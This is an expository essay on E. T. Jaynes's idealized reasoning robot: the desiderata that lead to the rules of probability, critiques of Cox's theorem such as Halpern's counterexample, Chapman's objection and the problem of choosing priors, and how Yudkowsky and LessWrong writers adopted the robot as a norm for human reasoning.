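# Jaynes's robot: an ideal reasoner and its use by rationalists and AI theorists

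## What Jaynes's robot is and why he invented it

Jaynes's robot is an imaginary machine that reasons from incomplete information. The American physicist E. T. Jaynes described it in *Probability Theory* (2003). It assigns each proposition a degree of plausibility, a number for how credible the proposition is given the available information, and revises that number when new evidence arrives. The robot draws conclusions but has no goals. Jaynes used it to work out which rules a reasoner should follow when it can't be certain, and he concluded that they must be the standard rules of probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, later presented the robot as a standard for human thinking.

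### Jaynes and his book

Jaynes (1922–1998) came to the subject from physics. Physics Today's obituary, *Edwin Thompson Jaynes* (2000), lists wartime work on microwaves, a doctorate at Princeton under Eugene Wigner, a decade at Stanford and, from 1960, a post at Washington University in St. Louis. In 1957 he published two papers on statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the behavior of gases and other bulk matter from the motion of their particles. He treated it as a problem of inference, in which a physicist knows a few facts about a gas and works out what to expect of it from those facts alone. On this view, which also underlies the robot, a probability describes somebody's information about the gas, not a property of the gas.

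Jaynes's book took nearly fifty years. In the preface to the manuscript of *Probability Theory*, Jaynes (1995) traces it to lectures he gave at Stanford in 1956 on the work of the mathematician George Pólya, who had studied how mathematicians guess at results before they can prove them. G. Larry Bretthorst, a former student of Jaynes, puts the start in 1954. In his note to an abandoned version, Jaynes's *Probability Theory With Applications in Science and Engineering*, Bretthorst writes that by the mid-1970s Jaynes had a publisher's contract and a nearly finished typescript. Jaynes never published it, for reasons Bretthorst did not know, and instead began converting the material for computer typesetting.

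Drafts of the new version went online years before Jaynes died and "achieved cult status", according to American Scientist's *Honesty in Inference* (2004). One of them, the 1996 "Fragmentary Edition" of Jaynes's *Probability Theory*, lists thirty planned chapters, but the printed book has only twenty-two. Jaynes had asked Bretthorst to finish the book. Bretthorst decided that adding his own chapters would make it a mix of two authors' work, so he didn't fill the gaps, though he turned some of the smaller ones into exercises. Cambridge University Press published the book in 2003.

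### The policeman and the jewelry store

The first chapter opens with a policeman walking down an empty street at night. He hears a burglar alarm and sees a jewelry store with a broken window. A man in a mask crawls out of the window with a bag full of expensive jewelry. The policeman decides at once that the man is dishonest.

The policeman has not deduced his conclusion. The man may own the store. Perhaps he was on his way home from a masquerade party without his key when a passing truck threw a stone through the window, and he went in to protect his stock. Nothing the policeman saw rules this out, but hardly anyone would say he reasoned badly.

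Jaynes reduces deduction to two patterns. If A implies B, then someone who learns that A is true can conclude that B is true, and someone who learns that B is false can conclude that A is false. However many such steps an argument takes, its conclusion is as certain as its premises. In daily life people seldom have the premises they need for deduction, so they fall back on weaker patterns. Learning that B is true makes A more plausible, and learning that A is false makes B less plausible. For example, if it is going to rain by ten o'clock, the sky will cloud over before then. Clouds at a quarter to ten do not prove that rain is coming, but they are a reason to change one's plans. The connection is logical, not causal, since rain at ten cannot cause clouds fifteen minutes earlier.

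The policeman has even less to go on. Burglars do not always climb out of windows in masks, so his premise is only that *if* the man is a burglar, such behavior becomes more plausible. Having seen the behavior, he may conclude that burglary has become more plausible. This argument looks weak and doesn't explain why he is nearly certain. It leaves out how much more plausible burglary becomes and what the policeman already knows. Jaynes asks the reader to imagine that every policeman meets such a scene several times a night and that the man always turns out to be innocent. Policemen would soon learn to ignore such scenes. Pólya had described these weak patterns of reasoning in words, and Jaynes wanted a version with numbers that explicitly included background knowledge.

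### Why a machine and not a brain

Jaynes's early paper *How Does the Brain Do Plausible Reasoning?*, which he wrote at Stanford in the 1950s, starts from the observation that human brains do plausible reasoning in a fairly definite way. In the book he sets the brain aside, complaining that questions about how people actually think are loaded with emotion and misunderstanding, and that nobody can yet settle them. He instead asks how one could build a machine that does useful plausible reasoning by clearly defined principles that express "an idealized common sense."

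The new question is how one should reason, so a psychologist who shows that people reason inconsistently has not refuted the theory. Jaynes says that anyone may choose any rules for a robot, and that a reader who finds no resemblance between this robot's reasoning and their own is free to design another. If the reader comes to trust the robot, Jaynes counts that as an achievement of the theory, not an assumption. People therefore still use their own judgment, both to choose the design requirements and to evaluate the finished robot.

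Describing reasoning as a program for a machine also requires precision. Jaynes recalls a talk on computers that John von Neumann, the mathematician and computing pioneer, gave at Princeton in 1948. Someone in the audience objected that a mere machine can't really think. Von Neumann asked to be told precisely what a machine could not do, for then "I can always make a machine which will do just that." Jaynes concludes that what limits thinking machines is our ignorance of what thinking consists of. Von Neumann's reply doesn't prove that machines can think, because it covers only operations that somebody can describe in detail and that finish in a finite number of steps. Jaynes answers further doubts by pointing out that the human brain thinks, but this assumes that a machine could do whatever the brain does. Von Neumann's challenge is still useful as a working rule for a theory of reasoning,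 because it excludes instructions that nobody could program, such as "weigh the evidence sensibly."

Toffoli (2004), in *Maxwell's daemon, the Turing machine, and Jaynes' robot*, groups the robot with two older inventions. James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being that sorts molecules to expose a problem in thermodynamics, and Alan Turing imagined a simple computing machine to discuss thought without too much "human baggage." Jaynes also had a practical use in mind. He writes that unaided common sense can choose between two very different explanations but is helpless with 10,000 observations and 100 hypotheses that differ only slightly, a problem that requires a computer and a theory of how to program it.

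### The five desiderata

Jaynes calls his design requirements desiderata, properties he would like the robot's reasoning to have. He avoids the word "axioms" because he is not asserting that anything is true. He treats it as a mathematical question whether any robot can satisfy all of them at once, and whether only one kind can.

Desideratum I requires the robot to represent degrees of plausibility by real numbers, with a greater number for a greater plausibility. Jaynes adds that a very small change in plausibility should mean a very small change in the number. Because each plausibility is a single number, the robot can't leave two propositions unranked or answer with a range such as "somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6." Jaynes's first reason for using real numbers is that the robot must store its plausibilities in some physical form, such as a voltage. This reason is weak because a circuit can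 store two numbers as easily as one. He also promises a theoretical defense in an appendix.

Desideratum II requires qualitative agreement with common sense. It fixes the direction in which plausibilities change, but not the amount. If a weather report makes rain more plausible, it must make "no rain" less plausible. If the report also leaves unchanged how plausible a flooded cellar is given rain, it cannot make it less plausible that both rain and a flooded cellar will occur.

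The remaining three define consistency. Under IIIa, if the robot can reach a conclusion in more than one way, every way must give the same result. To judge whether a suspect is both a burglar and armed, the robot could first consider whether he is a burglar and then, supposing he is, whether he is armed. It could also take the questions in the opposite order, and it must get the same number either way.

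IIIb requires the robot to use all the evidence it has that bears on a question. It may not ignore inconvenient evidence, so Jaynes calls it "completely nonideological." If the policeman's robot knows that the store's owner went to a masquerade party that evening, it has to take that into account.

IIIc requires the robot to represent equivalent states of knowledge with equivalent plausibilities. Suppose an urn holds ten balls that differ only in their numbers, and the robot knows nothing that favors one ball over another. Swapping the numbers on two balls leaves its knowledge unchanged, so it must give every ball the same plausibility of being drawn. IIIc also means that two robots with the same information must agree. Baierlein (2004), in a review of *Probability Theory*, accordingly puts Jaynes in an "objective degree-of-belief" school, which treats a probability as a degree of belief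 determined by the information rather than by personal taste.

Jaynes describes I, II and IIIa as "structural" conditions on the inner workings of the robot's brain. They govern how it combines plausibilities that it already has. IIIb and IIIc are "interface" conditions, which govern what information the robot takes in from the outside world and how it turns that information into numbers. The division matters because a robot could meet every structural condition and still reason, without contradiction, from a one-sided selection of the facts. Jaynes first derives his rules for combining plausibilities from the structural conditions, with help from a theorem of the physicist R. T. Cox. He needs the interface conditions only later, when he asks which numbers the robot should start with.

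### Bayes' theorem and the policeman

One of the resulting rules, the product rule, is enough to explain the policeman. Write p(A|B) for the probability of A given B. For a hypothesis H, new data D and background information X, the rule gives the probability that H and D are both true in two ways:

p(HD|X) = p(D|HX) p(H|X) = p(H|DX) p(D|X)

Dividing by p(D|X) gives Bayes' theorem:

p(H|DX) = p(H|X) × p(D|HX) / p(D|X)

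Here p(H|X) is the prior probability of the hypothesis, before the robot takes the data into account, and p(H|DX) is its posterior probability, after the robot has done so. Jaynes's draft chapter *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* (1995) warns that "before" and "after" refer to steps in a calculation, not moments in time. A scientist may collect data first and later learn something that belongs in the prior.

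The theorem is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × p(D|HX) / p(D|not-H, X)

The last factor, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true divided by their probability if it is false.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the odds of a burglary are 1 to 1,000 before the policeman sees the man. Suppose also that one burglar in 100 would be seen behaving this way, including the mask, bag and window, but only one innocent person in 10 million. The likelihood ratio is 1/100 divided by 1/10,000,000, which is 100,000. The posterior odds are then 100,000 to 1,000, or 100 to 1, a probability of about 99 percent.

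If one in 1,000 innocent people behaved like this instead, and the other numbers stayed the same, the likelihood ratio would drop to 10 and the posterior odds would be 1 to 100, a probability of about 1 percent. In both cases the sight of the masked man makes burglary more plausible, as the weak pattern implies, but in the second case the policeman should still think that the man is probably innocent. He can be nearly certain of guilt even if few burglars would act like this, as long as far fewer innocent people would. Jaynes explains the policeman's near-certainty in the original story in the same way. He says the behavior is "otherwise so very unlikely" that guilt becomes almost the only explanation left.

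Jaynes liked to do such calculations in decibels, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds, because evidence is then added instead of multiplied. The policeman's odds start at −30 decibels, and the evidence adds 50, bringing them to +20. With the more common kind of innocent behavior, the evidence adds only 10, and the odds end at −20. Jaynes thought one decibel was about the smallest change in plausibility a person can feel.

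In Jaynes's first exercise for the robot, eleven machines make widgets, and each machine's output goes into its own unlabeled box. Ten of the machines make one defective widget in six, and the eleventh makes one in three. The robot gets one box and must judge whether it came from the worst machine. The prior odds that it did are 1 to 10. Each defective widget the robot draws doubles the odds, and each good one multiplies them by 0.8, provided the box is large enough that a few draws hardly change its contents. After four defective widgets in a row, the odds are 16 to 10 in favor of the bad machine, which is a probability of only about 62 percent.

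### The limits Jaynes set

The robot considers only propositions that have a clear meaning and are definitely true or false. Jaynes believed both that Beethoven and Berlioz never met and that Beethoven's music has a better sustained quality than Berlioz's. The robot can consider only the first of these beliefs. Nobody is likely ever to settle whether the two men met, but they either did or did not. Jaynes hoped to relax this restriction later in the book.

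The robot also keeps only one number for each proposition, its plausibility. People judge at the same time whether a statement is plausible, welcome, important, amusing or morally right, so Jaynes compares a human state of mind to a point in a space of many dimensions. The news that your mother-in-law has wrecked your new car has many coordinates, while a claim about the refractive index of water has very few. Jaynes wants to find out whether a robot could measure plausibility with a single number without contradiction. He does not claim that plausibility in human minds has a unique numerical measure, and he invites others to try theories with more dimensions.

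The robot uses language like a small child. It takes every statement literally, misses hints and tells the truth even when that offends people. By von Neumann's principle, building a robot that caught such nuances would first require an exact theory of how to recognize them. Jaynes also doesn't ask the robot to reason from contradictory premises, since no answer could be correct, and he leaves p(A|BC) undefined whenever B and C cannot both be true.

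The preface adds a restriction that matters more in scientific work. Jaynes says a problem needs a model, a set of hypotheses and prior probabilities before anyone can apply Bayes' theorem, and that some scientific problems never reach that stage. For such early work he recommends the principle of maximum entropy, which picks the probability distribution that leaves the most uncertainty among those that fit the known facts. Even this requires a list of the possible outcomes. Jaynes also knew of no universal rule for choosing priors. In *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* he names four principles that had worked for different kinds of problem, and he expects more to be found.

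## Jaynes's case that a consistent reasoner must use probability

The robot starts with numbers for plausibility but no rules for combining them. In chapter 2 of his book, Jaynes derives the rules from the structural desiderata, which require that plausibilities be real numbers, that the reasoning agree with common sense, and that every valid way of reaching a conclusion give the same answer. His derivation is a version of Cox's theorem, which R. T. Cox published in 1946. According to the theorem, plausibilities that meet certain requirements must, on a suitable scale, obey the product and sum rules of probability.

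### The product rule

Jaynes writes A|C for the plausibility of A given C, which he has not yet shown must behave like a probability. He first argues that AB|C, the plausibility that A and B are both true given C, can't depend on A|C and B|C alone. The next person you meet may plausibly have blue eyes, may plausibly have black hair, and may plausibly have both. A blue left eye and a brown right eye are also each plausible, but hardly anyone has both. A formula that uses only the two separate plausibilities can't distinguish these cases.

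The robot needs B|C and A|BC, the plausibility of A once it has accepted B. If the right eye is brown, a blue left eye becomes very implausible, and the formula can take that into account. Four plausibilities might enter the formula (A|C, B|C, A|BC and B|AC), which makes eleven possible combinations of two or more. Jaynes reports that Myron Tribus checked all eleven in 1969. Only two never violated common sense in some extreme case: the pair above and the same pair with A and B swapped. So there is some function F with

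AB|C = F(B|C, A|BC)

Common sense also requires F to be continuous and to rise when either input rises, unless the other input stands for impossibility.

Desideratum IIIa now does most of the work. The robot can find the plausibility of three propositions together, ABC|D, by treating BC as a single proposition or by treating AB as one. Let x = C|D, y = B|CD and z = A|BCD. The two routes agree only if

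F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

This is the associativity equation, and it excludes some rules that look harmless. If the robot averaged its two inputs, then with x = y = 0.8 and z = 0.2, the left side would be 0.5 and the right side 0.65, so the robot would assign two different plausibilities to the same proposition.

Multiplication passes the test, and Jaynes shows that every other acceptable rule is multiplication on a different scale. Following Cox, he assumes that F is differentiable. By differentiating the equation and integrating the result, he finds that w(F(x, y)) = w(x) × w(y)^r for some function w and some positive constant r. Putting this back into the associativity equation leaves r = 1 as the only possibility, so

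w(AB|C) = w(B|C) × w(A|BC)

The function w only changes the scale on which plausibility is measured. A robot that combined its plausibilities by addition would also satisfy the associativity equation, but its numbers would be logarithms, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. Common sense requires that if A is certain, AB is as plausible as B, so w must be 1 for certainty. Jaynes chooses w = 0 for impossibility. He notes that the mathematician János Aczél reached the same solution without assuming differentiability, in an eleven-page proof.

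### The sum rule

As A becomes more plausible, not-A must become less plausible, so w(not-A|C) = S(w(A|C)) for some decreasing function S. This function has to fit the product rule. AB and BA are the same proposition, and the robot must reach the same value for it whether it starts from A or from B. Jaynes turns that demand into another equation:

x S(S(y)/x) = y S(S(x)/y)

Its solutions are S(x) = (1 − x^m)^(1/m), where m can be any positive number. It follows that the m-th powers of w(A|C) and w(not-A|C) add up to 1. With m = 2, for example, a robot might store 0.6 for rain and 0.8 for no rain, whose squares are 0.36 and 0.64. Jaynes defines p as w to the power m. The product rule keeps its form, and the sum rule becomes

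p(A|C) + p(not-A|C) = 1

Robots with different values of m store different numbers but reason identically. Jaynes compares p to the Kelvin temperature scale, which physicists prefer because it gives their laws the simplest form, not because other scales are wrong. The two rules are enough for any combination of propositions, because "and" and "not" can express every other connective. For instance, the rules give p(A or B|C) = p(A|C) + p(B|C) − p(AB|C).

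Jaynes concludes that any rules that use real numbers but differ in content from these must lead to inconsistency or break another desideratum. He has not proved his own rules consistent, as he acknowledges. He cites Kurt Gödel's theorem that no mathematical system can prove its own consistency, though the theorem covers only systems strong enough for arithmetic, and he leaves open whether principles from outside probability theory could supply a proof. For finite problems, anyone can check the rules' consistency by listing the possible cases, giving each a weight so that the weights total 1, and confirming that sums of these weights obey both rules.

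### Halpern's counterexample and the repairs

The derivation has a gap. It assumes that x, y and z can take any value in a continuous range, but Jaynes claims his theorems only for finite sets of propositions, which produce only finitely many plausibilities. Desideratum IIIa guarantees the associativity equation only for values that occur together when the robot reasons about three propositions in succession.

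The computer scientist Joseph Halpern, in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (1999), showed that the gap matters. His example has twelve possible cases in four groups of three. Within the groups the weights stand in the ratios 3:2:6, 5:6:8, 3:8:8 and 3:2:14, and each group is far heavier than the one before. Plausibilities come from these weights in the ordinary way, with one exception. Whenever the given information leaves all three cases of the last group open, Halpern shifts a tiny amount, δ, from the first of them to the second. The four groups then yield:

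- F(3/5, 5/11) = 3/11
- F(5/11, 11/19) = 5/19
- F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19
- F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19

For the values 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19, one side of the associativity equation is F(3/11, 11/19), which is 3/19, and the other is F(3/5, 5/19), which is slightly less. A robot confined to the twelve cases never meets these three values in succession, so it never computes the same plausibility in both ways. Halpern's F is smooth and increasing, and the plausibilities of a proposition and its negation add up to 1, but he proves that no change of scale turns these plausibilities into probabilities that obey the product rule.

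Terenin and Draper (2015), in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, conclude that Jaynes's proof as written is incorrect. It can be repaired, but the assumptions the repairs require are disputed. The logician Jeff Paris gave a rigorous proof in 1994 by assuming that the plausibilities come arbitrarily close to every possible triple of values. Terenin and Draper point out that this requires infinitely many propositions, so the theorem no longer covers a roll of two dice.

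Another way to avoid the counterexample is to assume from the start that the associativity equation holds for all values. Snow (1998), in *On the Correctness and Reasonableness of Cox's Theorem for Finite Domains*, argued that Cox had done so. Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, agreed that Cox had made this assumption but thought it made the theorem less persuasive. Associativity is a strong assumption, and the equation for negation needs a similar one. Consistency doesn't require the robot to satisfy either equation for values that never occur together.

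Dupré and Tipler, in *The Cox Theorem: Unknowns and Plausible Value*, instead require that plausibility keep its meaning when the scale changes, as a length does when converted from inches to centimeters. Their axiom rules out Halpern's example and needs no continuity assumption. According to Terenin and Draper, it also makes the theorem trivial to prove, which suggests that the axiom already contains most of the conclusion. Terenin and Draper's own repair, which covers the dice, requires the rules to stay consistent when the reasoner imagines the same event happening again.

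Halpern himself describes the repair closest to Jaynes's thinking. Suppose a single robot has to handle many problems, each of them finite, using the same F and S throughout. Together the problems can supply enough different values to force the associativity equation to hold, even though no single problem does. Halpern says this seems consistent with the philosophy of both Cox and Jaynes, and it suits the robot, which Jaynes meant as a general reasoner, not a device for one set of twelve cases. The repair still excludes a reasoner with only finitely many grades of belief. This fits poorly with Jaynes's argument that the robot must store its plausibilities in a physical form, since a digital memory of fixed size holds only finitely many values.

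### Van Horn's theorem

Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, drops the functions F and S altogether. He begins with propositional logic, the logic of "and," "or" and "not," and asks what a graded version of it must preserve. He has four requirements:

1. Replacing a statement with a logically equivalent one changes no plausibility.
2. Introducing a new symbol as an abbreviation changes no plausibility that doesn't involve the symbol.
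3. Adding irrelevant information changes no plausibility.
4. If the premises show that A implies B but not that B implies A, then A is strictly less plausible than B.

From these he proves that plausibilities must match the fractions from 0 to 1, and he derives their values. The probability of A given X is the number of ways of assigning "true" and "false" to the basic propositions that make both A and X true, divided by the number that make X true. For example, if the premise is that exactly one of a die's six outcomes occurs and that the outcome is odd, three assignments make it true. "1 or 2" is true in one of them, so its probability is 1/3.

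Van Horn rejects the setup of Halpern's example, which uses a plausibility function made for a single problem. He argues that logic has one relation of consequence for all subjects, so its extension should have one plausibility function for all problems. If one accepts this, the theorem holds for finite problems without assuming continuity.

The fourth requirement gives every logically possible world a probability above zero. A commenter on Van Horn's LessWrong post, *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic*, objected that this is "a pretty strong assumption." The reply was that a reasoner whose information doesn't rule a world out has no basis for giving it zero. I find the reply reasonable for finite problems, but the counting of worlds is a bigger problem.

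Suppose the basic propositions of Van Horn's robot are "raven 1 is black," "raven 2 is black" and "raven 3 is black," with no further premise. After the robot sees two black ravens, it still gives the third a probability of 1/2 of being black, because the third is black in one of the two remaining truth assignments. The robot can learn from experience only if its premises already connect the ravens. Van Horn notes that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had explicitly rejected weighting the assignments equally.

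### Why a single number

Halpern calls desideratum I a strong assumption, because it leaves no room for beliefs that can't be compared. A less demanding partial ordering ranks "rain" above "rain and wind," since the second can't be true without the first, but it may leave "rain tomorrow" and "the defendant is guilty" unranked. Its defenders think this represents poor information more accurately than a precise number does. Other theories use two numbers for each proposition, such as a lower and an upper limit, so that a reasoner can distinguish a well-tested coin from one that nobody has tossed.

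Jaynes answers in full in Appendix A of the book and summarizes his answer in chapter 1. He says that some theorists tried to build theories on comparisons alone, hoping for something simpler or more general, but achieved neither. He accepts that the foundations can be laid differently, but says "the final results will not be different." He also sees no possibility of a consistent theory without something that does the same job as desideratum I, which represents plausibilities by real numbers. His first point works well against theories that rank every pair of propositions, because the ranks in a finite list can be numbered. But defenders of partial orderings deny that every pair can be ranked, and Jaynes's failure to see an alternative doesn't prove that none exists.

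Van Horn has a stronger reply, which he repeats in a comment on his site, Bayesium. He argues that his theorem derives single numbers rather than assuming them. But he does assume that all the relevant information fits into a premise made of definite propositions. He raises the possibility that some background knowledge consists of "soft" tendencies for things to go together, but leaves it unresolved. People who want to answer "between 0.3 and 0.8" usually have that kind of knowledge in mind, so the theorem doesn't settle their case.

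### Which logic probability extends

Jaynes calls probability theory "extended logic" and presents its rules as the only consistent ones for inference of any kind. David Chapman, who has worked in artificial intelligence, disputes this in *Probability theory does not extend logic*, published on Meaningness. He accepts that probability extends propositional logic, but mathematicians and philosophers usually use "logic" to mean predicate calculus, which represents the internal structure of propositions and supports reasoning about "all" and "some."

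The standard example is the argument that all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal. Propositional logic can't derive the conclusion because it treats these as three unrelated statements. Predicate calculus can, and it can also combine quantifiers, as in "for every vertebrate there is some animal that is its father." Chapman imagines a DNA test indicating that Arthur and Harold, almost certainly two different animals, are both fathers of Edward. The result should weaken the belief that every vertebrate has exactly one father, but he argues that we can't explain how using probability theory alone, because it can't represent the connection between the particular case and the general rule.

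Jaynes had heard a similar complaint and dismissed it in a passage headed "Nitpicking." He wrote that the quantifiers only abbreviate "for all" and "there is a," so anyone who writes plain English already uses all the predicate calculus needed. This doesn't answer the objection, because being able to write "every vertebrate has one father" in English doesn't supply a rule for calculating the probability of that claim from the evidence about Edward.

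The objection has less force in finite problems. If there are ten ravens, "all ravens are black" is ten propositions joined by "and," which the robot can handle. A commenter on Van Horn's post similarly argued that probabilities over a finite list of possible worlds also cover relations between objects. The problem arises when the number of objects has no limit. If each raven independently has a probability of 1/2 of being black, the probability that all n ravens are black is 1/2^n, which shrinks toward zero as n grows. A robot that starts by assigning a general law a probability of zero can never raise it, whatever it observes. A different prior might avoid this, but the product and sum rules don't determine which prior to use.

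In a reply to Chapman, Van Horn defends Jaynes but agrees that probability theory doesn't extend predicate calculus. He says that Jaynes did not know mathematical logic well and failed to identify which logic he was extending. In Van Horn's view, people first use predicate calculus to build mathematical models and study their properties, and use probability afterward. Another reply, *Probability Does Extend Logic*, rejects the criticism as mostly a matter of notation and ambiguous English. Van Horn's concession seems right. It leaves the derivation intact, since Cox's theorem concerns only propositional logic, but it undercuts Jaynes's claim to have found the rules for inference of any kind.

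Chapman grants that Cox was probably right in practice. He knows of few or no successful applications of the rival systems for reasoning about uncertainty.

### Equal priors and the cube

The product and sum rules connect probabilities to one another but don't supply the initial probabilities. Jaynes gets these from desideratum IIIc, under which equivalent states of knowledge get equal plausibilities, as with the numbered balls in the urn. For the general case, he supposes that exactly one of the propositions A1 to An is true and that the robot's information B favors none of them. He then swaps the labels of the first two, so that the new A1 is the old A2.

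The old A2 and the new A1 are the same proposition, so they must have the same probability. But the robot has the same information about the relabeled problem as about the original, so by IIIc the new A1 must also have the same probability as the old A1. So A1 and A2 are equally probable. The same argument works for every other pair, and since the probabilities add up to 1, each must be 1/n. Jaynes follows the economist John Maynard Keynes in calling this the principle of indifference. If three of the ten balls in the urn are black, the probability of drawing a black one is 3/10.

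The argument needs a list of cases, and a continuous quantity doesn't come with one. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 meter, and the robot knows nothing else about them. If it spreads its probability evenly over the side length, a side under 1/2 meter has probability 1/2. If it spreads its probability evenly over the volume, which also runs from 0 to 1, the same event has probability 1/8, because a cube with a side under 1/2 meter has a volume under 1/8 of a cubic meter. Van Horn's counting method doesn't remove the conflict, since it gives 1/2 if the premise lists two equal ranges of length and 1/8 if it lists eight equal ranges of volume.

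Jaynes answers such puzzles by looking for changes that leave the robot's state of knowledge the same, as swapping labels did. He calls a set of such changes a transformation group. If the robot knows nothing about the scale of the cubes, switching from meters to feet should not change the form of its prior. Only a prior density proportional to 1/s, where s is the side length, meets this condition. The corresponding density for the volume v is proportional to 1/v, so the two descriptions now agree.

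They agree, but the robot still has no answer. The area under the curve 1/s is infinite near zero, so the probabilities can't add up to 1 unless the side has a minimum length. If the minimum is 10 centimeters, the probability of a side under 1/2 meter is about 0.70, and if it is 1 centimeter, about 0.85. The puzzle gives only a maximum, 1 meter, and a robot that knows this limit is no longer wholly ignorant of the scale, which weakens the reason for using 1/s.

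Jaynes blamed most past difficulties of this kind on ambiguously stated problems, and the cube problem fits that description. His method does better when a problem has more symmetry. In the nineteenth century, Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. Different ways of choosing the chord give 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4. Jaynes argued that the answer shouldn't depend on the circle's exact size or position, since the problem specifies neither, and this requirement gives 1/2. The desiderata don't determine which changes leave the state of knowledge the same, so someone must still judge that.

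## The LessWrong case for the robot as a standard for human thinking

Yudkowsky took the rules Jaynes wrote for a machine and applied them to people, mainly in the Sequences, essays he wrote between 2006 and 2009. Most of them first appeared on the blog Overcoming Bias and later moved to LessWrong, a forum for people who want to reason better. He treats probability theory as the standard for judging any thinking, including thinking that involves no calculation.

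### What Yudkowsky took from Jaynes

Yudkowsky was already using Bayes' theorem before Jaynes's book changed his view of it. In *My Bayesian Enlightenment* (2008), he recalls a puzzle in which a mathematician remarks that she has two children and that at least one is a boy. The problem is to find the probability that both are boys. The usual answer is 1/3, because one boy and one girl is twice as common as two boys. Yudkowsky answered 1/2. A mother with one of each could just as well have mentioned the girl, so only half of such mothers would make this remark. The remark is therefore as likely to come from a mother of two boys (1/4) as from a mother with one of each (1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4). The answer 1/3 is right if somebody asked her whether at least one was a boy and she said yes.

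Someone told Yudkowsky that this was the Bayesian answer, and that orthodox statisticians would not guess how likely she was to say one thing or the other. He replied that they were guessing too, since they had set the probability to 1.

Yudkowsky thought of Bayes' theorem as a very good tool until Jaynes's book persuaded him that probability theory was "The Rules, inviolable on pain of paradox." He admired how Jaynes reached the same answer by several routes and traced other people's conflicting answers to a particular illegitimate step. In *The Level Above Mine*, Yudkowsky writes that he lent the book to a friend, Mike Li, who compared Jaynes to "a thousand-year-old vampire," since vampires in fantasy fiction grow more powerful with age.

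Neither essay mentions the robot. Yudkowsky adopted the book's theory and its standard of proof, but he calls his ideal reasoner a perfect Bayesian. The mathematics is the same, but Jaynes offered the robot as a design that a reader could reject, while "perfect" already implies that people should want to resemble it. Later LessWrong writers discussed the machine again. LessWrong's list of posts on *ET Jaynes* includes two long 2023 reviews of the book. Jan Christian Refsgaard and a co-author refer to "the robot" throughout their review, while David Udell mostly calls it an "inference engine" in his.

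### Scoring a belief

Judging people against a standard requires a way to measure how far they fall short. Yudkowsky supplies one in *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* (2005), which cites Jaynes's 1996 draft. In one example, a light flashes red, green or blue, and before each flash a player divides a dollar of play money among the colors. Suppose the player wins whatever amount was on the right color, and that red comes up 60 percent of the time and the others 20 percent each. Dividing the dollar in those proportions earns 44 cents a round on average, but putting it all on red earns 60, so this payoff rewards exaggeration. Under a *proper* scoring rule, players do best by reporting exactly what they believe.

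Several scoring rules are proper, so Yudkowsky also requires that the total score be the same whether the experimenter scores two flashes separately or as one event. Suppose the player assigns 60 percent to green on the first flash and, given green, 25 percent to blue on the second. The probability of green followed by blue is then 15 percent. Logarithmic scores meet the requirement. In base 2, the two flashes score −0.74 and −2 bits, which add up to −2.74, the score for the combined event. Jaynes had derived the product rule from the same kind of requirement.

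The logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence heavily. Someone who gave 1 percent to what actually happened loses 6.6 bits, and someone who gave it zero loses infinitely many. Needless doubt also lowers the score. A person who says "98 percent" a thousand times and is wrong only five times would have scored better by saying 99.5. The scorer doesn't need to know how anyone arrived at a number, so the same rule can grade forecasts from a hunch, a horoscope or a computer simulation.

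### The mind projection fallacy

Jaynes used the term "mind projection fallacy" for mistaking a fact about one's own knowledge for a fact about the world. Suppose one robot has seen that the top layer of balls in an urn is red and another robot has not. They should give different probabilities that the next ball from the top is red, even though the urn is the same. The fallacy also makes some correct inferences look impossible. If an urn holds one red and one white ball, and someone draws both, learning that the second was red makes it certain that the first was white, because the connection between the draws is logical, not causal, as with the clouds and the rain.

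In the Sequences, Yudkowsky uses the example of a coin that you know is biased, but not in which direction. For you, the probability of heads on the first toss is 1/2, even though all you know about the coin is that it doesn't land heads half the time. He extends the idea beyond probability with the example of old science-fiction magazine covers on which an alien monster carries off a woman in a torn dress, as if her attractiveness were a property that any species would detect.

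The fallacy is real, but pointing it out doesn't refute frequentists, who interpret probability as long-run frequency. They can agree that your uncertainty about a coin is in your head, while its bias is a physical property, and still prefer to use statistics to study the bias.

### Probability as a law

Yudkowsky's essay *Beautiful Probability* borrows a case from Jaynes. Two medical researchers each treat 100 patients and cure 70. One had planned to stop at 100 patients, and the other to continue until the results showed a cure rate clearly above 60 percent. If the true cure rate is r, the probability of any particular record of 70 cures and 30 failures is r^70 × (1 − r)^30, and the second researcher's stopping plan doesn't change how that number depends on r. The robot therefore draws the same conclusion from both studies. A standard significance test treats them differently because it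 also depends on results that the researchers might have obtained but didn't.

vae, in *vae's Shortform*, a statistician's itemized summary of Yudkowsky's views, quotes a broader claim from *Searching for Bayes-Structure*. There Yudkowsky writes that any part of a thought process that helps to find the truth "must have at least a little Bayesian structure." His reasoning is that beliefs can match the world more often than luck would allow only if evidence has shaped them, and Bayes' theorem determines how strongly each piece of evidence favors one possibility over another. He accepted in the comments that the converse fails, since a program that follows the theorem from a bad prior can turn good data into garbage.

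Yudkowsky states the position most clearly in his 2018 essay *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking*. Toolbox thinkers regard methods as tools, each suited to some jobs, and suspect that anyone who talks about a single best method hasn't learned the others. Yudkowsky thinks they mistake a law for an instruction. He compares Bayesian updating to the Carnot engine of thermodynamics, an ideal heat engine that nobody can build. With a heat source at 600 kelvin and a cold side at 300, no engine can turn more than half the heat it absorbs into work, whether or not its builder has heard of Carnot. Likewise, Yudkowsky writes, nobody can get more evidence out of an observation than its likelihood ratio contains, and no other way of updating has a higher expected score than the Bayesian one.

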